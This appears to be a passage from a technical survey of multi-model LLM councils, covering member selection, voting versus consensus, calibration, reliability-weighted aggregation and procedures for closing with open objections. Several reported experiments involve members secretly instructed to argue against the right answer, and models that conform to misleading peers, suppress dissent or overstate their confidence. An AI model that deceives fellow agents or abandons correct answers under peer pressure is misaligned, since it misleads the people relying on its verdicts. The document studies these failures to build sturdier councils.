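In one exercise, which psychologists also use with people, the members ranked 15 items by their value for surviving on the Moon. One member received the experts' reasoning about every item. The team's ranking error was 79% larger than that member's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82% larger when the researchers told everyone. The members didn't defer to the expert even when they knew which member it was, so finding the expert was apparently not the main difficulty.

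In one transcript, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits regulate temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another member said there were points on both sides and proposed moving the unit up to eighth place. Teams did worse the more often they compromised like this, and larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromising also made teams more resistant to sabotage by one member, because the others diluted that member's influence too. These exercises used older, small models, and it is easier to compromise on a ranking than on a yes-or-no verdict.

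Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on 100 questions from each of five academic and factual tests. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always follows a member with the right answer. The gap to the best single model is much smaller.

| Test (% correct) | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | At least one member right |
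|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

On four of the five tests, the team scored within two points of its best member, a gap too small to show which was better with 100 questions. The team beat the vote on every test, by 2 to 14 points. A vote gives the weakest member as much weight as the strongest, and discussion seems to correct some of this. When the researchers told the team which member was best suited to each question, the team beat the best single model on four tests. But they used the answer key to choose that member, so a real council couldn't do the same.

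### Different models and different roles

Another way to vary a council is to give copies of one model different roles, such as a security expert, a tester and a sceptic. Pappu and colleagues point out that this doesn't give them different knowledge. A role can change what a member looks for. A member told to test unusual inputs may try an empty list it would otherwise have ignored. But if the model has a false belief about how a function handles empty lists, every copy will share it, whatever its role.

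Hossain and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether giving judges different roles makes their errors more independent. They ran each small model with two prompts, one asking it to choose between replies and one asking it to rate them first. On their main test, judges with different prompts shared as many errors as judges with the same prompt. Changing the format is a milder change than assigning a role, so the result doesn't rule out that a well-designed role would help.

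In Qian's experiment on survey questions, members of two-model councils were told to stress-test each other's positions. They leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies if they came from different companies, but in only 12.0% if they were copies of the same model. The copies mostly said they leaned towards agreement. A sceptic's role therefore produces more stated disagreement if a different model plays it.

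### Using past cases to choose

A council that regularly handles the same kind of question can choose its members by measuring their performance. Kohli found that the effective number of votes settles after about 200 cases. The council can use the same cases to measure how accurate each member is and which errors it shares with the others. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses such data to add members one at a time, each time choosing the model that adds the most information to what the existing members provide.

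Suppose A misjudged 20 of 200 past patches, B misjudged 24 and C misjudged 36. C is the least accurate of the three, but it correctly judged 14 of the 20 patches that A got wrong, while B correctly judged only 2 of them.

This does little to improve a majority vote, because A and B outvote C on the 18 patches where they are both wrong. The council still makes at least 18 errors, compared with 20 for A alone. C is more useful if it can raise objections that someone then checks, because a failed test counts no matter how many members expected it to pass. But C will also object to patches that A judged correctly, and each of those objections takes time to check.

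If the council votes, its designer should avoid giving one family of models a majority. With three models from one company and one each from two others, the first company's models decide every question on which they agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote instead. This can help when families differ in size and models in the same family make mostly the same errors, but it doesn't help when every family has the same number of members.

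## From the record to a verdict with a stated confidence

A council session ends with a record of answers, objections and replies, but the person who asked the question wants one verdict. The *aggregator* is the rule that turns the record into that verdict. Ideally it also gives a confidence, since a maintainer might merge a patch that is 95% likely to be safe but inspect one that is 60% likely to be safe.

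### Votes, required agreement and chairs

Voting is the most common way for a council to reach a verdict. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, found that 46.4% used a majority vote. A judge evaluated the arguments in 13.4%, and only 5.2% gave some members' votes more weight than others. The usual vote is more accurately called a *plurality* vote. A council can also require *consensus*, in which case members keep talking until enough of them accept the same answer.

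*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules. Each council had three copies of Llama 3 playing different experts. Under the voting rules, members talked for three rounds and then picked one solution, ranked them all, approved as many as they liked, or divided points among them. Under the consensus rules, one member proposed a solution and the others agreed or disagreed in turn. The session ended when more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed.

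The table averages results across the rules of each kind. It leaves out approval voting because members approved so many solutions that 59% of the approval-voting sessions on MMLU ended without a decision. "Alone" means one copy of the model reasoning step by step.

| Test (score, %) | 8B: alone | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: alone | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
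| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues use the small model's results to recommend consensus for knowledge questions (the first three tests) and voting for reasoning (the last three). Consensus leads by 2.8 points on average on the knowledge tests, and voting leads by 13.2 on the reasoning tests. But the lead on reasoning comes mostly from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, where the small model failed to follow the instructions both alone and under the consensus rules. The larger model followed them, and the gap disappeared.

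Most of the remaining lead, nearly all of it, comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Consensus did worse on questions with an answer and better on those without, so the consensus councils were probably too quick to call questions unanswerable. On StrategyQA, the two kinds of rule score within a point of each other with both models. Consensus's advantage on knowledge questions also shrinks to 0.7 points with the larger model, which did better alone on all three of those tests.

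Chance could explain many of the remaining differences. In a council of three, "more than half" and "more than 66%" both require two members to agree, so these two consensus rules should give the same results. Their scores still differed by up to 3.5 points with the small model and 3.9 with the large one. Differences between consensus and voting could also come from the amount of discussion, because consensus sessions averaged 1.4 rounds and voting sessions 3.4.

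How members arrived at their answers mattered more than how the council counted them. On StrategyQA, the small model's accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every member wrote its own first draft, and by 7.4 points when members also stopped discussing and saw only each other's solutions from the previous round. Keeping the first answers independent is therefore probably a more important design concern than choosing between voting and consensus. A consensus rule needs a fallback in case members never agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal questions, requires unanimity at first but accepts a two-thirds majority when the rounds run out.

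A single decision-maker can replace the vote count. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, added a judge that picks one of the members' solutions, and found that it suited the same kinds of task as voting. A chair can instead write a new answer, but this doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Stan and Napoletano gave the answers of their three-member council to a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote a joint answer. The joint answers were right on 71.8% of true-or-false claims, compared with 73.4% for a plurality vote on the members' first answers.

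A chair is more useful when the result is a text. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate for people and produce a joint statement. According to a model that scored ten deliberations, the most actionable statements came from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific. When the representatives wrote the drafts and ranked them, the winning statements were more representative of the participants' views.

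Voting works particularly badly on lists of faults. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), members looked for faulty steps in chains of reasoning, and a majority vote kept a fault only if most members had named the same step. Between 86% and 93% of the faults it kept were real, but it found only 38% to 63% of all faults. Pooling every member's findings gave most of the benefit of having several reviewers, and discussing the faults beat pooling in only four of six councils. In the patch review, only B noticed the problem with the empty list, so a vote on objections would have removed that objection. A council should pool its objections and vote only on the verdict.

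### Agreement is not a probability

The share of members who agree can overstate how likely a verdict is to be right. If A, B and C all accept the patch, that share is 100%, but unanimous councils in Stan and Napoletano's data were wrong 18% of the time.

Expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of verdicts with similar stated confidence:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

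Suppose a council of three returns 200 verdicts. It is unanimous on 100 of them, so it states a confidence of 100%, and 82 are right. On the other 100 it splits two to one, so it states 67%, and 60 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.067, or about 0.12.

A council's stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. If half of all claims are true, a council that always states 50% has a calibration error of zero, even though it can't distinguish true claims from false ones. Its Brier score would be 0.25, where a perfect score is 0. Stan and Napoletano chose their settings by the Brier score for this reason.

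How much to discount a unanimous answer depends on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of maths problems, but only 76.9% on hard science questions and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13.4% to 22.3% of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical tests. On a fourth, written to challenge experts, 79.0% were wrong.

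Part of the reason is that one plausible wrong option can attract all the incorrect votes, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out. Models can also share an interpretation of the material that people don't. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. They agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels, and their majority labels were no closer to the reference than the best single model's.

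Asking members how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that after a debate, answers given with 90% confidence or more were right about 58% of the time. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence did slightly better, at 62.9%. In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of Ministral stated an average confidence of 98.1% on GSM-Hard after debating, although only 14.4% of their answers were right. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than when they revised alone.

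Outside evidence is somewhat better at separating correct agreement from wrong agreement. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a test that asks the models the question again and gives them retrieved documents with evidence against their answer. The models gave up 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Simply telling them to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. If 13% of unanimous answers are wrong, and the documents overturn 20% of these and 4% of the right ones, an overturned answer has about a 43% chance of having been wrong. The check is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers pass it.

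### Weighing members by their record

If A has been right more often than B, its vote should count for more. Probability theory gives the best weight. Suppose a member is right with probability p, whether the claim is true or false. It then supports a true claim with probability p and a false one with probability 1 − p. Its support is therefore p / (1 − p) times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so a vote in support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by that factor, and a vote against divides them by it.

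When the members' errors are independent, the factors multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of the claim = starting log-odds + log(p / (1 − p)) for each supporter − log(p / (1 − p)) for each opponent

The council accepts the claim if the total L is above zero, and the probability that the claim is true is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ). Nitzan and Paroush published this weighting in 1982 and proved that no other rule for independent voters makes fewer errors. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adds that equally accurate members get equal weights, so a plain vote is already the best rule for independent copies of one model.

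In the patch review, let A have a reliability of 0.74, and B and C 0.68 each. These are, to two decimals, the values that Stan and Napoletano measured for their members on true-or-false claims. Using natural logarithms, A's weight is log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, and B and C have log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75 each. If the claim starts at even odds, the possible results are as follows:

| Votes on the claim that the patch changes nothing else | Total | Chance that the claim is true |
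|---|---|---|
| A, B and C support it | 2.55 | 93% |
| A and C support it, B opposes it | 1.05 | 74% |
| B and C support it, A opposes it | 0.46 | 61% |

B and C together outweigh A, so the verdict is the same as in a plain vote, and the weights affect only the confidence. If 80% of similar claims have turned out to be true, the council's starting log odds are log 4 = 1.39, and the chance in the second row rises from 74% to 92%.

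Suppose instead that A and C have been right only 20% of the time. Each has a weight of log(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39, so their support lowers the total. With B still opposed, the total is −1.39 − 1.39 − 0.75 = −3.53, which gives the claim a 3% chance of being true. A plain vote accepts the claim by two to one, but the weighted vote rejects it. The negative weights make sense because, on yes-or-no questions, reversing the answers of a member that is right 20% of the time gives answers that are right 80% of the time.

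With more than two options, a member can be wrong most of the time and still do better than guessing. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight log(p × m / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right and m is the number of wrong options. With four options, a member that is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −0.29, instead of the −1.39 that log(p / (1 − p)) would give, because it is only slightly worse than chance, which is 25%.

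These probabilities are too high if members make the same mistakes. When all three members support the claim, the formula gives it a 93% probability of being true, but unanimous councils in Stan and Napoletano's study were right only 82% of the time.

### Counting moves instead of reading them

Stan and Napoletano apply this weighting to a whole session in a method they call Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation. It uses only the record of typed moves (propose, challenge and concede), not the prose. A proposal counts as a vote for its answer, a concession as a vote for the answer it accepts, and a challenge as a vote against its target's answer. If there are only two answers, a vote against one counts as a vote for the other.

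The method also ignores the confidence that members report. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled these numbers across all 4,500 sessions, no result changed. Sounding sure or writing a persuasive argument therefore gives a member no influence unless doing so persuades other members to change their moves.

To measure reliability, the program takes cases with known answers and counts what share of each member's moves pointed to the right one. It then adjusts this share:

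adjusted reliability = b + κ × (member's reliability − average reliability of the council)

The settings b and κ are chosen to give the best Brier score on the labelled cases. A low b lowers the council's confidence. With b = 0.60 and κ = 1, the reliabilities of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68 become 0.64, 0.58 and 0.58, and three supporting votes give a confidence of 77% instead of 93%. A high κ exaggerates the differences between members' reliabilities.

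Members make several moves per session, and someone who repeats a position three times hasn't supplied three independent pieces of evidence. The method allows for this by treating each reliability as an estimate that the session itself can revise. Let α be the adjusted reliability times a strength s, and β be s − α. On a question with two answers, a member with c moves for an answer and d against it contributes

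log [ B(α + c, β + d) / B(α + d, β + c) ]

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. For one supporting move, this is just the log-odds weight. Suppose the adjusted reliability is 0.75 and s is 4. One supporting move raises the odds by a factor of 3, and three raise them by a factor of 10. Three independent votes would have raised them by a factor of 27.

A drawback of this bookkeeping is that B's challenge counts the same whether it identifies the call that fails or only describes the patch as risky. An argument graph is meant to take the content of an objection into account, though the argument strengths in it are a model's guesses. Stan and Napoletano chose to leave the content out because a misleading argument can fool whoever judges it.

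### Better calibration, few better verdicts

Stan and Napoletano tested the method on three sets of 500 true-or-false claims, with three sessions per claim. The members were Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The table includes a more detailed version of the method, which also learns which wrong answers each member tends to give.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
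| Plurality of first answers | 73.4 | 0.160 | 0.212 |
| Best single member | 74.4 | 0.067 | 0.182 |
| Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation | 75.1 | 0.016 | 0.181 |
| The same, with error patterns | 75.8 | 0.017 | 0.173 |
| Argumentative LLMs | 78.8 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Plurality, recalibrated | 73.4 | 0.006 | 0.184 |

The basic method is 1.7 points more accurate than plurality (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4), but its lead over the best single member could easily be due to chance (interval −0.4 to 1.6). With the unadjusted weights in the patch example, A could never outvote B and C together, so weighting would not have changed any verdict. With the adjusted weights, A can outvote them. If b = 0.58 and κ = 3, for example, A's reliability becomes 0.70 and the others' 0.52, so A decides every case. Some of the gain over plurality may therefore come from following the best member.

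Simple recalibration can also produce the large improvement in calibration. It uses labelled cases to replace each stated confidence with the share of verdicts at that level that proved right. When three members decide yes-or-no questions by plurality, this mostly means counting how often unanimous and split verdicts are right. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.160 to 0.006, slightly lower than the more elaborate method achieved. It is therefore enough when only calibrated confidence is needed.

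Argumentative LLMs, the system that builds a graph of arguments for and against each claim, had the highest accuracy without using the council. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which is stronger than any council member, so the comparison doesn't show that argument graphs are better than weighted votes in general. The council session cost about $0.0015 per question, roughly as much as running Argumentative LLMs. Stan and Napoletano describe their own method as free because it requires no model calls after the session.

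The discussion barely improved the accuracy of these verdicts. The weighted method was right 74.8% of the time using only the first-round answers and 75.1% using the full record. The later rounds changed 353 of the 4,500 verdicts, correcting 185 and making 168 wrong. They helped somewhat more on four-option questions from MMLU, where they corrected 82 verdicts and introduced 51 errors.

With more than two options, weighting no longer improved accuracy. Plurality scored 61.9% on a medical research test with three options and 77.0% on MMLU, while the basic method scored 61.4% and 76.4%. The basic method was badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.30 and 0.18, because it treated related moves as separate evidence. Giving all the evidence less weight reduced these errors to 0.05 and 0.04 without changing any verdict.

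### Members that are persistently wrong

Weighting has a much larger effect when some members are reliably wrong. Stan and Napoletano measured this in their experiment where one or two members of each three-member council were secretly told to argue against the right answer. These members had the same role in the labelled cases, so their low reliability was visible in advance.

| Accuracy on true-or-false claims (%) | All members sincere | One unreliable | Two unreliable |
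|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 73.4 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| Chair writes the answer | 71.8 | 56.1 | 48.3 |
| Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| The same, with error patterns | 75.8 | 81.2 | 89.2 |

Plurality voting returns the unreliable members' answer once they are in the majority. The chair does little better, because their arguments often sway its verdict. The weighted method gives these members negative weights, so their moves count as evidence for the opposite answer.

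In one session, two unreliable members argued that a true claim was false. The third member, which was sincere, switched to their side in the second round and back in the third. The adjusted reliabilities were 0.37 and 0.44 for the unreliable members and 0.75 for the sincere one. Their moves contributed 1.18, 0.24 and 0.71 respectively to the log-odds that the claim was true, which gave a confidence of 89%. Two thirds of the log-odds total came from the two members that had argued against the claim.

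Accuracy was higher with two unreliable members (89%) than with none (76%) because the unreliable members identified the right answer and avoided it. On a yes-or-no question, reversing their votes reveals that answer. An ordinary faulty model does not first identify the right answer. When Stan and Napoletano instead replaced one member with the very weak Llama 3.2 1B, the basic method scored 70.5% and plurality 68.4%. This smaller gain is a better guide to the benefit of weighting a weak but sincere member.

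The same experiment provides the strongest evidence against discussion. With two unreliable members, the basic method was right 93.3% of the time when it used only first-round moves and 73.6% when it used the full record. These figures differ slightly from the table because the weights were refitted for each comparison. Using only first-round moves was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered three kinds of task, two versions of the method, and one or two unreliable members.

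In later rounds, the unreliable members persuaded some of the sincere ones to abandon right answers. Even a single unreliable member got sincere ones to adopt its answer 10.9% of the time on true-or-false claims and 18.6% of the time on the medical questions. The program can reverse the votes of a member known to be unreliable, but it can't detect when a normally reliable one has been misled. A council that might contain unreliable members should therefore base its vote on the first answers and use the later rounds to collect objections for someone to check.

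### Labelled cases and changing members

The method needs cases with known answers. Stan and Napoletano report that about 25 are enough, but whether that is enough depends on what the labels are for. In one of their tests on true-or-false claims, accuracy was 70.7% with 25 labelled cases and 72.2% with 500. That 1.5-point difference is almost as large as the method's advantage over plurality.

If a member is right 70% of the time, its score on 25 cases will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a member with a reliability of 0.20, but not to tell 0.74 from 0.68. Splitting the data further makes each estimate less precise. When Stan and Napoletano measured a separate reliability for each member's proposals, challenges and concessions, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.3%. To trust B more on edge cases than on style, a council would need many more past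 patches.

Members' records seem to carry over between similar tasks. Stan and Napoletano measured reliability on two of the three sets of claims and applied it to the third, with each set taking a turn as the third. This gave better confidences than plurality voting on all three sets and better accuracy on two.

Rozza and colleagues weight models without using labels. Their method starts from a guess about which answers are right, rates each model by how well its answers match, uses the ratings to improve the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. They tested it with nine small models on 1,560 questions in maths, science, general knowledge and common sense. It scored 76.9%, which was 2.0 points above the best single model (interval 0.5 to 3.6) and not significantly different from the same weighting fitted on labelled questions. Counting each model's probabilities over all the options,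 instead of only its top choice, improved on a plain vote by 8.4 points, and the weights added another 5.5.

Agreement alone can't show who is right if most members are wrong in the same way. On a yes-or-no question, two members who always lie and one who tells the truth produce the same pattern of agreement as two honest members and one liar. Stan and Napoletano tried a similar method without labels on their council of three, and accuracy fell to 17.8% with two unreliable members. Even with only sincere members it scored 65.9%, less than a plain vote, because it copied one member on every question. Nine models give such a method more evidence than three, but even a large council needs some labelled cases to rule out a shared error.

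Labels also go out of date. If a member is reliable in the labelled cases and becomes unreliable later, the council keeps giving it too much weight until someone refits the weights. Stan and Napoletano tested this by making two members unreliable only after the weights were set. Accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a plain vote, because the method gave those two members the most weight. When the two were already unreliable in a fifth of the labelled cases, accuracy recovered to 45%, and when they were unreliable in all of them, it reached 72%. Refitting on recent cases therefore helps, and a shift in the fitted reliabilities can serve as a warning. Refitting doesn't help when a different member is unreliable each time. In a simulation where two randomly chosen members had 40% of their votes corrupted, the basic method scored 55.7% and plurality voting 56.2%.

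A council can add a test result to the same calculation without any of this history of the members. Suppose a test of the empty list passes for 95% of sound patches and 10% of faulty ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, and a failure by 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.056. With A and C in favour and B opposed, the claim had a 74% chance of being true. A pass raises that to 96% and a failure lowers it to 14%, so the test outweighs the three votes combined.

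## Closing a session while objections remain

Suppose A and C support the patch at the end of the last round and B still objects. The council can keep talking until B agrees, or it can close with the objection open. Waiting for agreement is risky, because members may agree for bad reasons or may never agree.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how quickly disagreement disappears when seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code are correct. The models voted once without contact, then saw each other's verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning for three rounds. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and to 99.3% after three, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one model dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts in the first vote, but none did after the third round.

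Arguments explain little of this rise in unanimity. When the models judged the code again without seeing any peers' answers, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did when they exchanged arguments. When they saw peers' verdicts without the reasoning, it rose 92% as much. These figures cover only 291 of 600 pieces of code, because Shu dropped every piece for which a model returned an unreadable verdict. The dropped pieces were more contested, so dissent may last longer on hard cases. Still, to record who disagreed, a council should store the first votes before asking its models anything else.

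A member that gives in may still have its reason for disagreeing. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal representations while scripted peers all gave a different answer. Models that yielded still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, although this doesn't show that they believed it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion helps more when the instructions tell members not to withhold dissent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that groups can lose facts as well as opinions as they reach agreement, and suggests keeping a shared list of evidence and caveats.

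Other groups never settle. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), models had to agree on a number but had no stake in which one. They often failed even without saboteurs, and larger groups failed more often. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. But the three-model chat rooms of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues almost always agreed, so whether a group settles depends heavily on the task and the instructions. Stopping at the first majority isn't safe either. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority may not last, because members can revise their answers in the next round.

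Human standards bodies also close discussions while objections remain. Resnick, writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, holds that a group has rough consensus once it has addressed every issue, even if it hasn't accommodated every one. Under the rules of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a group should move on once its chair believes that the group has duly considered the dissenters' concerns.

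### How DCI closes

Prakash's four-member council, DCI, has a closing procedure built on this idea. With the settings from his experiment, it works as follows:

1. Each member privately submits its view of the problem, its proposals and concerns, its confidence, and criteria for judging the result.
2. The program merges duplicate proposals, splits those that contain several ideas, and keeps at most five options.
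3. Members support, challenge or suggest changes to each option. They can add a new option before the last round if it is clearly different, plausibly better and backed by evidence.
4. The council revises the options, drops any that another option clearly beats, and keeps at most three finalists.
5. Each member scores the finalists on every criterion.
6. The program tests whether the session can stop. If it can't, the council returns to step 3 for a second and last round.
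7. If the second round also fails the test, a fallback rule picks one finalist.
8. The program writes the final record.

An option's total in step 5 is

total = sum over criteria of weight × sum over members of (score × confidence × strength of evidence × fit)

where "fit" stands for how relevant the member's expertise is to the criterion. A member that claims twice the confidence therefore has twice the influence. That is a doubtful choice, since several of the experiments on discussion found that stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

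The session can stop in step 6 if the top option leads the second by a set margin, if enough members support it, or if no remaining objection is fatal. Because passing one test is enough, high scores from A and C could end the patch review on the margin alone, even if B's objection is fatal. (The pseudocode in Prakash's paper also checks the margin first, and leaves out the test for majority support.) A council that takes objections seriously should require that no fatal objection remains and that one of the other two tests is met. It also needs a rule about who decides whether an objection is fatal, which the procedure doesn't specify. If A and C decide, the test adds little to their votes, but if B decides alone, it can block every session until the rounds run out.

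The fallback has four rules, and each applies only if the one before it gives no clear winner. The first picks the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. With three finalists, each may win one comparison and lose one. The second rule, minimax regret, then picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best score on any criterion is smallest. Suppose that merging the patch now scores 9 for speed and 3 for safety, fixing the empty-list problem first scores 6 and 8, and rejecting the patch scores 1 and 9. The best score on each criterion is 9. Merging falls short by up to 6 points, fixing first by up to 3 and rejecting by up to 8, so fixing first wins. The third rule picks an option that is good enough under many different assumptions. If that fails too, the Integrator, the member whose role is to combine the others' ideas, chooses between the top two.

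### Why it ends, and what that proves

The procedure must end because everything that could prolong it is limited. It has at most two rounds, five options and three finalists, and members can't add new options in the last round. Members can open separate sessions on parts of the problem, but only two levels deep and with at most 50 rounds in total. The fallback always produces a winner because one member chooses in its last step.

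Prakash's proof counts rounds but doesn't limit how often the program may ask a member to correct a malformed move, so a member that never got the format right could hold up a round forever. All 45 sessions in the experiment ended with a decision.

Guaranteeing that a session ends is easy, though, since a program that picked an option at random after two rounds would end just as reliably. Prakash says that the procedure guarantees neither truth nor the best option. He also warns that a formal process may create unwarranted confidence when all the members have the same gaps in their knowledge.

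### The record of the patch review

Suppose that B has replied to A's test by saying that it passes the empty list to a different function, and that the council then closes by majority. The final record could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Merge the patch. A and C are in favour and B is against, as in their first answers. |
| Confidence | 74% that the patch changes nothing else, given the members' past reliability. |
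| Settled | The patch fixes the crash. Nobody objects. |
| Open objection | Callers that pass an empty list now get an error (B). A cites a passing test, and B says that it calls a different function. Nobody has made the call that B describes. |
| Minority report | B would not merge until this call gives the same result with the old and the new version. |
| Next action | Make the call with both versions before the next release. |
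| Reopen if | The results differ, or a user reports an error with an empty list. |
| How the session closed | By majority support after two rounds, without agreement. |

The open objection and the minority report are separate because B could stand by its objection and still think it too minor to delay the patch. The objection would then stay in the record, but there would be no minority report.

B's entries contain what the W3C asks for in a formal objection: the disputed decision, the arguments against it and, if possible, changes that would remove the objection. Each condition for reopening is an event that a person could observe, because a condition such as "if doubts remain" would let B restart the discussion whenever it liked. Similarly, according to a 2010 comment in a W3C working group, new information is a reason to reopen a decision, but the group should merely record a disagreement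 it has already considered.

In this example, the council should make the call before closing, because it takes a minute and the maintainer would learn more from it than from the three votes. The record is more useful for objections that the council can't settle in time, such as a doubt about how customers use the function.

### DCI against simpler methods

Prakash compared DCI with four simpler methods on 45 tasks. A newer model from the same Gemini family as the members scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing which method produced them. In the method he calls voting, a judge chose the best of four independent answers, which is closer to picking a draft.

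| Tasks (average quality) | DCI | Single model | Voting | Self-consistency | Free debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining partial information (5) | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.30 | 9.08 | 9.03 |
| Late evidence (5) | 9.24 | 9.60 | 9.26 | 8.80 | 8.45 |
| Risk analysis (5) | 8.48 | 8.85 | 8.03 | 8.77 | 7.83 |
| Competing positions (5) | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.68 | 7.83 | 8.24 |
| Policy (10) | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.26 | 8.97 | 8.03 |
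| Software architecture (10) | 8.13 | 8.73 | 9.19 | 8.22 | 5.78 |
| Routine decisions (5) | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.86 | 8.96 | 8.58 |
| All 45 tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 8.65 | 7.75 |
| Tokens per task | 237,565 | 3,809 | 31,987 | 21,249 | 9,458 |

DCI beats only free debate overall, and it uses far more tokens than any other method. Its poor score on routine decisions only partly explains its low rank. On the other 40 tasks, it averages 8.60, still behind the single model (8.96), voting (8.77) and self-consistency (8.61).

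More than half of DCI's lead over free debate on those 40 tasks comes from the ten architecture tasks, where debate did unusually badly. Without them, the lead shrinks from 0.95 points to about 0.49. DCI also did slightly worse than free debate on tasks with competing positions, which Prakash had included to test whether preserving disagreement helps. There were only five such tasks, so the result is weak evidence on that question.

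The judge came from the same model family as the members, which is a weakness, but this probably didn't decide the ranking, because the methods being compared used the same model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored a sample of 20 results, and both placed DCI above free debate and below voting and the single model. Prakash also worries that model judges may prefer the coherence of single-author text. He did not have people check the scores.

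The fallback decided 51% of the sessions. The others could also end without agreement, because a lead in the scores was enough to stop a session.

### Facts split between members

DCI came first only on tasks that require combining partial information, where it led the single model by 0.31 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.49) on five tasks. Such tasks seem ideal for a council when each member knows something that the others don't. Here the members may all have had the same facts, whatever their roles, because the pseudocode passes the same problem to each of them. The single model also received the full problem.

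*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) splits the facts among the members of a group. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the right answer depends on facts that are each known to only one member. In one task, four members choose between three places of shelter. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The members can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

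Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model given all the facts. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model DCI uses, did better than most at 55.0%. Li and colleagues then used 18 of the tasks to investigate why groups chose wrongly.

| Procedure (% correct on 18 tasks) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
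| A secretary summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Members disclose all their facts first | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The members could combine the facts once they had them, but they rarely shared the ones that only they knew. The procedure in the third row has two rounds in which each member shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each member then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. This is much simpler than DCI, but nobody has compared the two on the same tasks.

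Assigned dissent had mixed effects. On three of the tasks, telling one of four members to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. DCI has Gemini 2.5 Flash play a Challenger. The adversarial role is more extreme than the Challenger, and three tasks are very few, but the result is a reason to test such a role with the model that will play it.

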